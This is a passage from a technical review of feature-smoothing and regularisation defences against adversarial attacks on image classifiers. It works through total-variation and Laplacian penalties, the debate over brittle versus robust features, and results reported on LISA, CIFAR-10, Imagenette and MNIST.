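TV(F) = Σ ( |Fᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Fᵢ,ⱼ| + |Fᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Fᵢ,ⱼ| )

The training loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times the average total variation of the first layer's feature maps. Training uses only ordinary images, without stickers.

A single row of five activations shows what the penalty favours.

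| Row of activations | Differences between neighbours | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 0, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 5 | 10 |

The first two rows have the same sum, but only the spike incurs a penalty. A single edge, as in the third row, incurs half the penalty of a spike of the same height, so the network can still mark where an object begins. The last row raises three positions instead of one, yet its penalty is no larger than the spike's. In a two-dimensional map, the penalty for a raised patch grows with its perimeter. A 3 × 3 patch incurs three times the penalty of a single raised position but covers nine times the area, so total variation penalises small disturbances more than broad ones relative to their area.

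Raju and Lipasti also tried a penalty on the difference between each feature map and its own moving average. With an average over three positions, the spike in the first row leaves a difference of length 4.1, and five equal values leave none. Another version adds a layer that filters each feature map with its own small grid of learned weights, called a kernel. It penalises the largest weight in each kernel:

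λ · Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖∞

This discourages any one weight from dominating. A kernel with nearly equal weights computes something close to a local average, so it blurs the feature map.

All these versions act only on the first layer. When Raju and Lipasti put blurring filters in higher layers, accuracy on clean images fell. They found that feature maps in those layers often change rapidly from one position to the next, even for an unaltered stop sign, and suggested that the network needs these changes to classify the image.

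### The traffic-sign experiments

The experiments used a small network with three convolutional layers and the 18 most common classes in LISA, a collection of American traffic signs. Raju and Lipasti used 40 photographs of stop signs for the attack.

Raju and Lipasti first tested fixed blurring filters on stickers designed for the unfiltered network. Without a filter, these stickers changed the network's answer on 90% of the photographs. Blurring the image with a 5 × 5 filter lowered this to 67.5%, and blurring the first layer's feature maps with the same size of filter lowered it to 17.5%. But the feature-map filter reduced accuracy on unaltered stop signs from 100% to 87.5%. They hoped to lose less accuracy by letting the network learn its own smoothing.

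They then gave the attacker full access to each trained network. The attacker tried to turn the stop signs into each of the 17 other classes, and the table below gives the success rate for the class that worked best. In a further test, Raju and Lipasti adapted the sticker attack to each defence. For the two feature-map penalties, they added the penalty to the attacker's own loss to steer the attack towards stickers that left the feature maps smooth. For the learned filters, they restricted the sticker to patterns that vary slowly across the image.

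| Training | Clean accuracy | Sticker attack succeeds | Adapted sticker attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91% | 90% | – |
| Total variation, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Difference from moving average | 84.5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Learned 5 × 5 filter | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |
| Learned 7 × 7 filter | 87% | 30% | 35% |
| Adversarial training | 77.9% | 20% | – |

The moving-average penalty appeared to work best until the attack was adapted to it. The total-variation penalty was much more robust to adapted attacks, and it reduced clean accuracy less than adversarial training did. The adversarially trained network also did slightly worse against stickers made with the total-variation term, which succeeded on up to 27.5% of the photographs.

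These results come from so few images that each photograph counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the rise from 17.5% to 20% is one more stop sign. Against a second network with a smaller total-variation weight of 10⁻⁵, the adapted attack did worse than the original, succeeding 25% of the time instead of 30%. This is not surprising, because the penalty applies only during training, so an attacker gains nothing from keeping the feature maps smooth unless this happens to lead to a better sticker. The adapted attack on the main total-variation network also changed the images only about a fifth as much as the original attack, so it did not show how well an attacker could do with equally conspicuous stickers.

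The protection did not extend to attacks that change the whole image. Raju and Lipasti ran PGD for ten steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and it succeeded on every image against all of their smoothed networks. They had designed the defence for a disturbance confined to one area of the sign.

### Filters built into the network

A penalty changes the weights learned in training but not the network's design, while a filter is part of the network and smooths the feature maps every time it classifies an image. The two are easy to confuse because both produce smoother maps.

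Feature denoising, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a type of filter. They noticed noisy patterns in the feature maps of attacked images, so they built denoising operations into the network and trained it adversarially. Raju and Lipasti point out that combining the two makes it hard to tell how much robustness the denoising provides by itself.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared adversarial training with and without such a filter, which makes the filter's contribution easier to see. Their block takes the feature maps A from an early layer and computes

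A + C(G(A))

where G blurs each map with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average that favours nearby positions, and C is a learned step that mixes the maps at each position. The table gives clean accuracy first and accuracy under PGD second.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9% / 9.5% | 79.9% / 67.7% | 80.3% / 66.8% |
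| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 4.8% | 80.5% / 54.3% | 80.8% / 53.9% |
| Imagenette | 96.3% / 1.6% | 70.8% / 12.2% | 66.6% / 13.5% |

Almost all the robustness comes from adversarial training. On the first two datasets, the filter changes clean and robust accuracy by less than one point each. On Imagenette, it raises robust accuracy by 1.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The effect may be small because the block adds the blurred maps to the original ones, so a sharp disturbance in A can still reach the next layer.

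Bhusal and colleagues were mainly interested in saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's decision. Adversarial training made these maps concentrate on fewer pixels but change more between images for which the network gave nearly the same output. The filter partly reversed this instability. On Fashion-MNIST, a measure of it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 with adversarial training and fell to 11.77 with the filter, but on CIFAR-10 the filter only lowered it from 2.55 to 2.54. In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the maps from the filtered network the easiest to understand, against 27% for adversarial training alone. Stable maps may be useful, but producing them is a different goal from resisting attacks.

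A designer can also add smoothing to a finished network. Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) did this with a network trained on ImageNet in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, and tested it on PGD images they had made for the network without smoothing. As they increased the smoothing, accuracy on these images rose and then fell, because mild smoothing removed part of the attacker's change but heavy smoothing also removed detail the network needed. Smoothing the feature maps helped less once they had smoothed the image enough. They stress that the defence assumes attacked images are noisier than clean ones, and that this may not hold for more advanced attacks.

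### Why slow changes pass through

Any pattern of changes to an image can be written as a sum of waves. High-frequency waves alternate between neighbouring positions, while low-frequency waves rise and fall over many positions. Spatial smoothing mostly removes the high frequencies.

Suppose a filter replaces each value in a row with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If the attacker's change alternates between +a and −a, each average contains two values of one sign and one of the other, so the filter reduces the change to a third of its size. If the change is a wave that repeats every 30 positions, neighbouring values are nearly equal, so more than 98% of the change remains. If the attacker shifts every position by the same amount, the filter doesn't reduce the change at all.

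Total variation also penalises rapid changes more than slow ones. Over 30 positions, the alternating change has 29 differences of size 2a, so its total variation is 58a. One slow cycle of the same height has a total variation of only about 4a. Training with the penalty therefore pushes the first layer strongly to suppress rapid changes but only weakly to suppress slow ones.

An ℓ∞ budget doesn't require neighbouring pixels to change in different directions, so an attacker can use all of it on low-frequency patterns. The 5 × 5 filter in the traffic-sign experiments was vulnerable to similar patterns, and restricting the stickers to low frequencies raised the attack's success rate from 47.5% to 75%. Against the 7 × 7 filter, the success rate rose only from 30% to 35%, and Raju and Lipasti had to restrict the stickers to even lower frequencies to achieve that.

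### Smoothness of class boundaries from layer to layer

*Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) uses a different penalty, meant to keep a network from sharply changing the distances between images of different classes. If two such images have nearly the same pixels, the network can only move them far apart by greatly amplifying their small differences, which the penalty should discourage.

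At each layer, the training program builds a graph from the images in a batch:

1. Treat each image as a point in the graph.
2. Connect every two images with an edge, and set its weight to the cosine similarity of their features. This is 1 if the two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Put the weights in a matrix A, and put each image's total edge weight on the diagonal of a second matrix D.
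4. Compute the graph's Laplacian, L = D − A. (L here is a matrix, unrelated to the requested bound.)

For each class c, let s be a vector with a 1 for every image in the class and a 0 for every other image. The quantity that matters is

sᵀLs = sᵀDs − sᵀAs

The term sᵀDs adds up the weights of every image's edges in the class, so it includes each edge between two of these images twice. The term sᵀAs includes only those internal edges, also twice. The difference is therefore the total weight of the edges between the class and all other classes. It is zero when the network has made the class completely dissimilar from the rest.

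Four images are enough to work through the calculation. Suppose A and B are cats and C and D are trucks, with these similarities before and after a layer:

| Pair | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both cats) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C and D (both trucks) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and D | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B and D | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Before the layer, the edge weights of cat A sum to 1.3 and those of cat B to 1.1, so sᵀDs for the cats is 2.4. The term sᵀAs counts the edge between the two cats twice and equals 1.0. The difference, 1.4, is the total weight of the four edges between cats and trucks. After the layer, those four edges total 0.6. With only two classes, this difference is always the same for the trucks as for the cats.

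The penalty for the layer is the size of the change, added up over the classes:

δ = | Σ over classes of ( sᵀLs after − sᵀLs before ) |

Here δ is |−0.8 − 0.8| = 1.6. The program averages δ over the layers, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the cross-entropy loss. The similarity between the two cats rose from 0.5 to 0.9, but this doesn't add to the penalty, which ignores pairs of the same class.

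With three or more classes, a rise for one class can cancel a fall for another in this formula. A later version, in Lassance's doctoral thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), avoids this by taking the absolute value for each class before adding. In the 2018 experiments, Lassance and colleagues got their best results by replacing L with L². To compute sᵀL²s, you square each image's total similarity to the images on the other side of the class boundary, then add up the squares. This gives more weight to images that resemble many images across the boundary.

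Lassance and colleagues describe the penalty as making distances change slowly from layer to layer, but the formula adds up absolute differences, so it acts like total variation along the depth of the network. If the similarity between cats and trucks falls from 1.4 to 0.6 without ever rising, the total penalty is the same whether the fall happens in one layer or over ten. The penalty lowers the total separation and discourages moving classes apart and back together, but it doesn't by itself favour spreading the separation evenly across layers.

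The penalty also doesn't control each pair of images. If the four similarities between cats and trucks changed from 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, their sum would still be 1.4 and the penalty would be zero. Lassance and colleagues chose a sum over a strict limit such as a Lipschitz bound, partly because they expected that allowing distances only to shrink could hurt performance. The penalty never compares an image with an altered copy of itself, so any effect on feature movement is indirect. Lassance tested for this effect in the thesis by adding 100 random disturbances to each of 1,000 training images and estimating how much the network stretched them. As the disturbances grew, penalised networks stretched them less than ordinary networks did. However, random disturbances, like the hinge penalty's random neighbours, can miss the direction that the network stretches most.

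### What the Laplacian penalty achieved

In their main experiments, Lassance and colleagues compared the penalty with Parseval training, which pushes each layer's weight matrix towards one that preserves distances. They trained ten 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with each method, starting from different random weights. *Graphs for deep learning representations* reports each method's accuracy on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.01.

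| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.1% | 1.18% |
| Parseval | 89.7% | 1.72% |
| Laplacian penalty | 86.8% | 5.2% |
| Both | 87.2% | 5.6% |

The penalty lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points. It more than quadruples accuracy under attack, a gain of about four points, but the attack still succeeds on almost 95% of the images.

Lassance also checked for gradient masking by attacking the networks with FGSM images made for a different network. On images made for an ordinarily trained network, the Laplacian network classified 69.7% correctly and the Parseval network 57.8%. Lassance concludes that gradient masking did not cause the improvement. The test partly supports this, because the attack did not use the defended network's gradients. But a single FGSM step aimed at another network is a weak attack, so the result doesn't show how well the defended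 network would resist a stronger attack that also avoids its gradients.

The penalty added little to adversarial training. With PGD at a budget of 8/255 in both training and testing, it raised accuracy under attack from 32.8% to 33.7% and left clean accuracy at 76.4%. It helped the same networks much more when Lassance randomly erased 40% of their intermediate features to simulate faulty hardware, raising accuracy from 35.2% to 55.6%. A penalty may therefore do little against attacks on a network's input even when it makes the network much more tolerant of internal errors.

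The loss of clean accuracy did not recur on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Averaged over three networks, clean accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.4% and accuracy under FGSM from 20.5% to 23.0%. These networks had a different design and were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, so the dataset may not explain the different result.

### Similarities modelled on the visual cortex

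The Laplacian penalty compares similarities in one layer with those in the next. In 2019, Li and colleagues proposed a penalty that compares them with similarities in the brain of a mouse. They used the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex that processes images. Recordings of neurons are noisy, so they trained a separate model to predict the neurons' responses and used its output. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, give the penalty as

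λ · Σ over pairs of images ( arctanh S_network − arctanh S_brain )²

Each S is a cosine similarity for the same pair of images. S_network is a weighted average over several layers, with weights learned during training. The arctanh function magnifies differences between similarities close to 1 or −1, so the penalty is strictest for pairs whose representations in the brain model are almost the same or almost opposite.

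Attias and colleagues suspected that the method did not need brain data. They found a correlation of 0.83 between the similarities from the brain model and the cosine similarities of the images' pixels. Using pixel similarities as the target improved resistance to random noise and to one attack, but not to FGSM images made for another network. They then simplified the target, setting it close to 1 for pairs of images with a pixel similarity above a threshold, usually 0.8, close to −1 for pairs below −0.8, and to 0 for all other pairs. This version worked about as well as the brain data on all three tests.

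The simplified target makes the network give similar features to images with similar pixels, so it comes closer than the Laplacian penalty to limiting how much the features change when the input changes. But two images that count as similar can still be far apart. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart, much more than an attack usually needs. The penalty therefore constrains the features of broadly similar images but doesn't prevent a much smaller change in the input from changing the features sharply.

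Attias and colleagues examined the penalty's protection with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions and gradually shrinks a change that fools it. The smallest changes it found for the penalised networks had relatively more low-frequency content, which suggests that these networks relied more on the slowly varying parts of an image. The penalised networks were also more robust than unpenalised ones to ordinary image distortions, especially high-frequency ones. The penalty protects mainly against the same rapid changes as spatial smoothing, even though it contains no filter and does not compare neighbouring positions.

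The protection also depended on the attack. Neither the pixel version nor the brain version helped against SimBA, which changes one pixel or one wave pattern at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence in the correct class. Attias and colleagues tested only attacks without access to the defended network's weights, so their results don't show how much of the gain would remain under PGD.

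## Does smoothing remove brittle features?

A feature-smoothing penalty can work as intended only if attacks succeed by reversing brittle features and the penalty makes the network stop relying on those features. Experiments largely support the idea that common attacks reverse brittle features, although some attacks work without doing so. That smoothing removes these features is much less certain, because a network can meet a limit on how fast its features change and still rely on a brittle signal.

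### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks exploit useful signals by training a network on data in which only those signals pointed to the right class. They did this in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, using a fixed rule that gives all images of one class the same wrong target.
3. Alter each image slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target class, and give the altered image that label.
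4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong; a picture that still shows a dog might be labelled "cat". A network trained on these labels nevertheless classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4%.

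The two-signal problem shows why this is possible. In it, x₁ is large but right on only 90% of images, and x₂ is faint but always right. Suppose the rule swaps the two labels and the attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, which is enough to reverse x₂ but not x₁. On the altered images, x₂ then always matches the new label, and x₁ disagrees with it 90% of the time. A new network trained on these images will classify every ordinary image correctly if it follows x₂, but only 10% of them if it learns to reverse x₁. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 suggests that the new network there learned both kinds of rule to some extent.

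Ilyas and colleagues also chose targets at random, and accuracy rose to 63.3%. This version is less convincing because an attack towards "cat" can also make an image's robust features very slightly more cat-like, which may help the new network when targets are random. Under the fixed rule, the robust features still strongly indicate the original class, so learning from them should lower accuracy on ordinary images.

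A companion experiment removed brittle features from the training images instead. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and recorded its embedding of each training image. For each recorded embedding, they altered an unrelated image until its embedding matched, then gave it the original training image's label. A network trained normally on these altered images had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they built the images from an ordinary network's embeddings, the new network did well on clean images but had almost no robustness.

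Ilyas and colleagues found that even ordinary training gives a fairly robust network if the brittle features are gone, which is good evidence for the premise of the defence. But they obtained their robust features from adversarial training, so the experiment does not show that a smoothing penalty would select the same ones.

### Attacks that do not use brittle features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that carry almost no useful signal. His attack changes an image so that one network chooses a wrong target class while ten other networks still classify it correctly. If the attack reversed a signal that all the networks had learned, it would fool the other ten too, so it has to use weaknesses specific to the network under attack.

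He compared this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and then repeated the wrong-label experiment with both sets of images.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a freshly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the attacked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The new network's accuracy was 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it learned to associate the visible objects with the wrong labels. It gave the shifted label on 75.9% of ordinary images. Nakkiran's attack is almost as successful as PGD against its intended target, but a network can learn nothing useful from the changes the attack makes.

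Nakkiran also built a problem with no brittle signals. The images are entirely black (−1) or white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to reverse its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran argues that it later needed a high Lipschitz constant to assign different labels to nearly identical images.

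Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They argued that because such features exist, correcting overfitting and similar faults will not by itself make networks robust. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of why attacks transfer between networks, because when he prevented his examples from transferring, new networks also stopped learning anything useful from them.

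The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A defence that removes brittle features should weaken PGD, and especially attacks made for another network, but it may leave the faults that Nakkiran exploited. A smoothing penalty could help with those faults too, because it discourages steep changes whatever their cause. In the black-and-white problem, it would discourage the network from fitting the wrong labels, which would raise accuracy under attack even though there was no brittle feature to remove. This makes a similar gain on real images harder to interpret.

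### The rescaling objection

Suppose a network's embedding contains the brittle signal at its original size, h = x₂. The Lipschitz constant of h is 1, so a hinge penalty that allows Lipschitz constants up to 1 is zero. The head can then classify every image by the sign of x₂, and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can still reverse every answer. The head can also multiply h by 10, which does not change the predicted classes but makes the network more confident and so lowers the cross-entropy loss.

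Rescaling the embedding can also lower a penalty that has no threshold. If every number in the embedding shrinks by a factor of 100 and the head's weights grow by a factor of 100, the network gives the same answers, but a penalty on the squared Jacobian norm of the embedding falls by a factor of 10,000. Rescaling doesn't change which features count as brittle, because the definition puts every feature on the same scale.

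Penalising the head as well makes rescaling expensive. Suppose that the embedding multiplies a signal by a, the head multiplies it by b, and training adds λa² + μb² to the loss. If the signal needs a total amplification of K = ab, the cheapest way to achieve it costs

2K · √(λμ)

To produce an output of size 1, x₁ needs K = 1 and x₂ needs K = 10. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the total penalty is 0.2 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. With μ = 0.0001, these fall to 0.02 and 0.2, and with no penalty on the head, both can be made arbitrarily small. A strong penalty on the embedding can therefore achieve little if the penalty on the head is weak.

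Khan and colleagues train the embedding and a linear head jointly, with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, a light penalty on large weights that partly constrains the head. They conclude that with this kind of head, smoothing has almost no benefit on datasets other than MNIST. Both rescaling and the penalty's use of random neighbours instead of adversarial ones could contribute to that result.

The prototype head, which compares an embedding with stored examples, offers some protection of its own. It has no weights that could amplify one coordinate of the embedding, and enlarging the whole embedding does not change which example is nearest. But training can still produce stored examples that differ mainly in the brittle coordinate, and then that coordinate determines the predicted class.

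Competition with the classification loss gives only limited protection against the embedding shrinking. It prevents the embedding from collapsing to a single point, because no head could then tell the classes apart. But the embedding can still become small if the head's weights are large, since the classification loss depends only on the head's output. Small features do slow the head's learning under plain gradient descent, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies. Khan and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, which partly offsets this. Competition also cannot affect a head that they fit after freezing the embedding.

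### Measures that rescaling cannot fool

A designer can detect rescaling by dividing the embedding radius by the stretch. This ratio is 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, however x₂ is scaled. The requested bound alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

Engstrom and colleagues used a related measure for whole layers, in a discussion of why some networks are better than others at copying artistic styles. They divided the largest movement that an attack can cause in a layer's features by the typical distance between two images:

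R(f) = E[ max over allowed δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ] / E[ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ]

Here x and x′ are two randomly chosen images. A low R means an attack moves the features little compared with how much they usually differ between images. In the two-signal problem with a budget of 0.2, an attack can move x₂ by 0.2, while two random images differ in x₂ by 0.1 on average, so R is 2. For x₁ the figures are 0.2 and 1, so R is 0.2. Multiplying either signal by a constant leaves R unchanged.

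Even this measure can miss a brittle feature that shares a layer with a robust one. If the embedding contains both x₁ and x₂ at their original sizes, R is about 0.28 because the large differences in x₁ dominate the average. The layer then looks robust even if the head uses only x₂. Checking whether a network has dropped a brittle feature therefore requires examining each feature and how much the head uses it.

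### What attacks on smoothed networks look like

The changes an attack makes to an image give some evidence about which features a network uses. When the attack is on an ordinary network, these changes usually look like noise. If they resemble parts of the target object instead, the network probably relies at least partly on features that people recognise.

In *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) made this comparison for several training methods. They first showed why smoothing might imitate adversarial training. For a small change δ to an input x, the loss at x + δ is approximately the loss at x plus δ · ∇ₓL. The worst change within an ℓ∞ limit of ε raises this estimate by ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Adversarial training with a small ε is therefore close to ordinary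 training plus a penalty on the gradient. The ordinary loss trains the network to separate the classes, and the penalty makes its output change slowly as the input changes.

They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, some with this gradient penalty and others with a penalty based on the Jacobian of the output. To see what each network had learned, they started from random noise and ran 2,048 steps of PGD towards a chosen class, with no limit on the total change.

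The ordinary network produced mostly unrecognisable patterns. With the gradient penalty, the images showed tyres and an outline for a car, a head and tail for a bird, antler-like shapes for a deer, and a mast and water for a ship. The Jacobian-type penalty gave more scattered versions of these. Adversarial training gave the clearest images, including some that Helland and VanHoudnos could recognise as whole animals or vehicles.

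Smoothing did not produce recognisable features when training put too little weight on classification. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty on the difference between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. With a penalty weight of 10,000, the network labelled every image "ship", and attacks on it produced nothing recognisable. With a weight of 6, TRADES resisted attacks better than the other methods but gave less recognisable images than ordinary adversarial training.

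These results suggest that smoothing can lead a network to use more robust features, but they do not show that the network stops using brittle ones. An unlimited attack can add large, visible shapes, but an attacker limited to small changes might still reverse a faint signal that the same network uses. Helland and VanHoudnos judged the images by eye, without a panel of independent viewers. Khan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ross and Doshi-Velez that used human evaluators, who found the mistakes of gradient-penalised networks more plausible than those of other defended networks. Both studies penalised the loss or output, so a penalty on intermediate features might have a different effect.

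### When robust and brittle features overlap

Real features may be harder to separate than those in the two-signal problem, where a network can drop x₂ and keep x₁. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many brittle features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features respond to. For example, a network might recognise dogs by the texture of the nose, which an attacker can alter more easily than the shape of the whole animal.

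One experiment tested whether brittle and robust features are related. It used networks trained on wrong labels, which should have learned only brittle features. The test images were made to match the embeddings of adversarially trained networks, as in the work of Ilyas and colleagues, so that only robust features should reveal the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance.

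Networks trained with random wrong labels classified 21% to 23% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. When the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, which prevents traces of robust features from helping, accuracy was only 11% to 14%. The result was clearer on the nine-class version of ImageNet, where the fixed-rule networks scored 22% to 24%, against 11% for guessing. The test assumes that matching a robust embedding adds no brittle patterns to the image. If it adds some, part of the accuracy could come from them.

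Features may also overlap inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers this as an alternative explanation of adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. On ordinary images, few features are active at once and the interference is small, but an attacker can make it add up. If 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an attack activates each of them by 0.2, the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.

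Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units. Changes to the data that increased superposition made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones. In larger image classifiers, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how accurately another network could rebuild a layer's output from a few features at a time. The rebuilt output was more accurate for adversarially trained classifiers.

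On this account, a network can learn something useful from wrongly labelled adversarial examples because the attack activates combinations of individually useful features. Making the network robust would then require separating these features, since dropping them would discard useful information. Gorton and Lewis studied adversarial training, so it remains open whether a smoothing penalty also separates the features or only makes the whole layer less sensitive.

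Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, sorted individual units in adversarially trained networks. They added noise to the last convolutional layer, adjusting the amount for each unit to find how much that unit could tolerate while the network still gave the correct answer. They called units with a high tolerance robust and the others brittle. In one CIFAR-10 network, the brittle units alone correctly classified 34.8% of clean images and 20.6% of images attacked with PGD.

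This suggests that even adversarial training leaves some brittle features in use. The exact figures are less reliable because the procedure uses the correct label to sort the units. The robust units alone scored 99.9% on clean images, against 79.7% for the complete network, so some of their accuracy must come from the label used in sorting.

### Why accuracy under attack is weak evidence

Most evidence that smoothing removes brittle features is indirect. Khan and colleagues, for example, measure accuracy under attack and the average stretch of the embedding, but neither shows which signals the network uses.

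The two-signal network shows that robust accuracy is a poor measure of how much a network relies on a brittle signal. With a Lipschitz limit of 1, the brittle signal, x₂, contributes about 2% of the output on an image where both signals agree. With a limit of 10, it contributes 39%. Robust accuracy is 90% in both cases, because x₁ still just outweighs x₂ after the attack. A slightly larger attack budget would lower the second network's robust accuracy.

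Robust accuracy can also rise because smoothing corrected overfitting, as it might in Nakkiran's black-and-white problem, or because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Robust accuracy might be low even though a network has stopped using brittle features, because the network still has faults of the kind that Nakkiran's attack exploits.

The companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues could provide a more direct test. A researcher could build training images from the embedding of a smoothed network, train an ordinary network on them and attack it. If smoothing had removed the brittle features from the embedding, the ordinary network should become more robust, as happened with images built from an adversarially trained network. Shrinking the embedding alone would not produce this result, because the method normalises each step of the search for matching images. The smoothed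 network's head would still need a separate check, because it might rely heavily on any remaining brittle features.

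## What happens to clean and robust accuracy?

On handwritten digits, smoothing has made networks much harder to attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On colour photographs, a penalty on the embedding has reduced clean accuracy by two to ten percentage points, and the gain in robust accuracy has depended on the head, the attack and the rest of the training procedure.

### Three heads on the same embedding

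Khan and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the head. For each dataset, they trained the same embedding network with and without the hinge penalty, and gave each version three heads in turn: linear, support vector machine (SVM) and prototype. The prototype head stores one image per class, which starts as a random training image and has its pixels adjusted during training.

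The table gives the average clean accuracy over five runs. Each run used four fifths of the official training images for training and the remaining fifth for testing, with a different fifth held out each time.

| Head | Embedding | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette-160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ordinary | 98.24% | 78.97% | 73.20% |
| Linear | smoothed | 98.36% | 76.31% | 65.19% |
| SVM | ordinary | 98.34% | 78.79% | 78.14% |
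| SVM | smoothed | 98.46% | 76.82% | 68.35% |
| Prototype | ordinary | 97.82% | 79.18% | 76.40% |
| Prototype | smoothed | 98.09% | 76.49% | 67.19% |

On MNIST the smoothed networks have slightly higher clean accuracy, but the 0.12-point gain with the linear head is only about 14 of the 12,000 images in each test part. Smoothing lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.0 to 9.8 on Imagenette. In their analysis of the requested bound, Khan and colleagues cite these same figures and write that clean accuracy stays within one percentage point of the baseline, but that is true only on MNIST.

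Slow convergence probably explains part of the accuracy loss on Imagenette. An undertrained linear head does not explain it, because the SVM, which Khan and colleagues fit separately to the finished embedding, loses even more accuracy from smoothing than the linear head. The smoothed embedding itself must therefore separate the classes less well.

The clearest gain in robustness is on MNIST. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, the smoothed prototype model keeps about 53% accuracy, while every unsmoothed model is near zero. Under the single-step FGSM attack, it keeps about 81% at the same budget and 43% at 0.40.

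For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Khan and colleagues report the average ℓ₂ length of the change needed to fool a network, rather than accuracy. On MNIST, smoothing raised this length from 1.57 to 2.93 with the prototype head, and from 0.91 to 1.79 with each of the other two. It roughly doubled the length for all three heads, so by this measure the benefit of smoothing on MNIST hardly depends on the head.

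On CIFAR-10, smoothing showed no benefit for the prototype head under the same attack. The average length of the change to the image was 0.194 with and without smoothing. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, a change of that length moves each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps that image files usually use. On Imagenette, the average rose from 0.387 to 0.414 with smoothing, but this increase is smaller than the variation between runs. Two runs gave 0.36 and 0.46 for the unsmoothed linear model.

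The CIFAR-10 results were more favourable under FGSM and PGD, with the smoothed prototype model the most robust of the six. On Imagenette, the smoothed SVM did best under PGD at the budgets where any model still had substantial accuracy. The smoothed prototype model led under FGSM from a budget of about 0.016 upwards. At the largest budget, 0.067, it led by 10.8% to 3.7%, but giving every image the same label would also score about 10% on ten classes.

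Khan and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the other two heads, linear and SVM. In their results, they write that smoothing clearly helps both heads on both photograph collections at small budgets, and that the advantage shrinks as the budget grows. In their discussion, they write that the improvement is confined to MNIST. The two statements are compatible only if the discussion refers to larger budgets.

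They are more consistent about the importance of the head. Even without smoothing, the prototype head resisted all three attacks better than the linear and SVM heads on the same embedding, and its clean accuracy was never more than two points lower. They had expected smoothing to help the SVM as much as the prototype head, because both are designed to leave a wide margin around the decision boundary. It helped the SVM less, and they leave the reason open.

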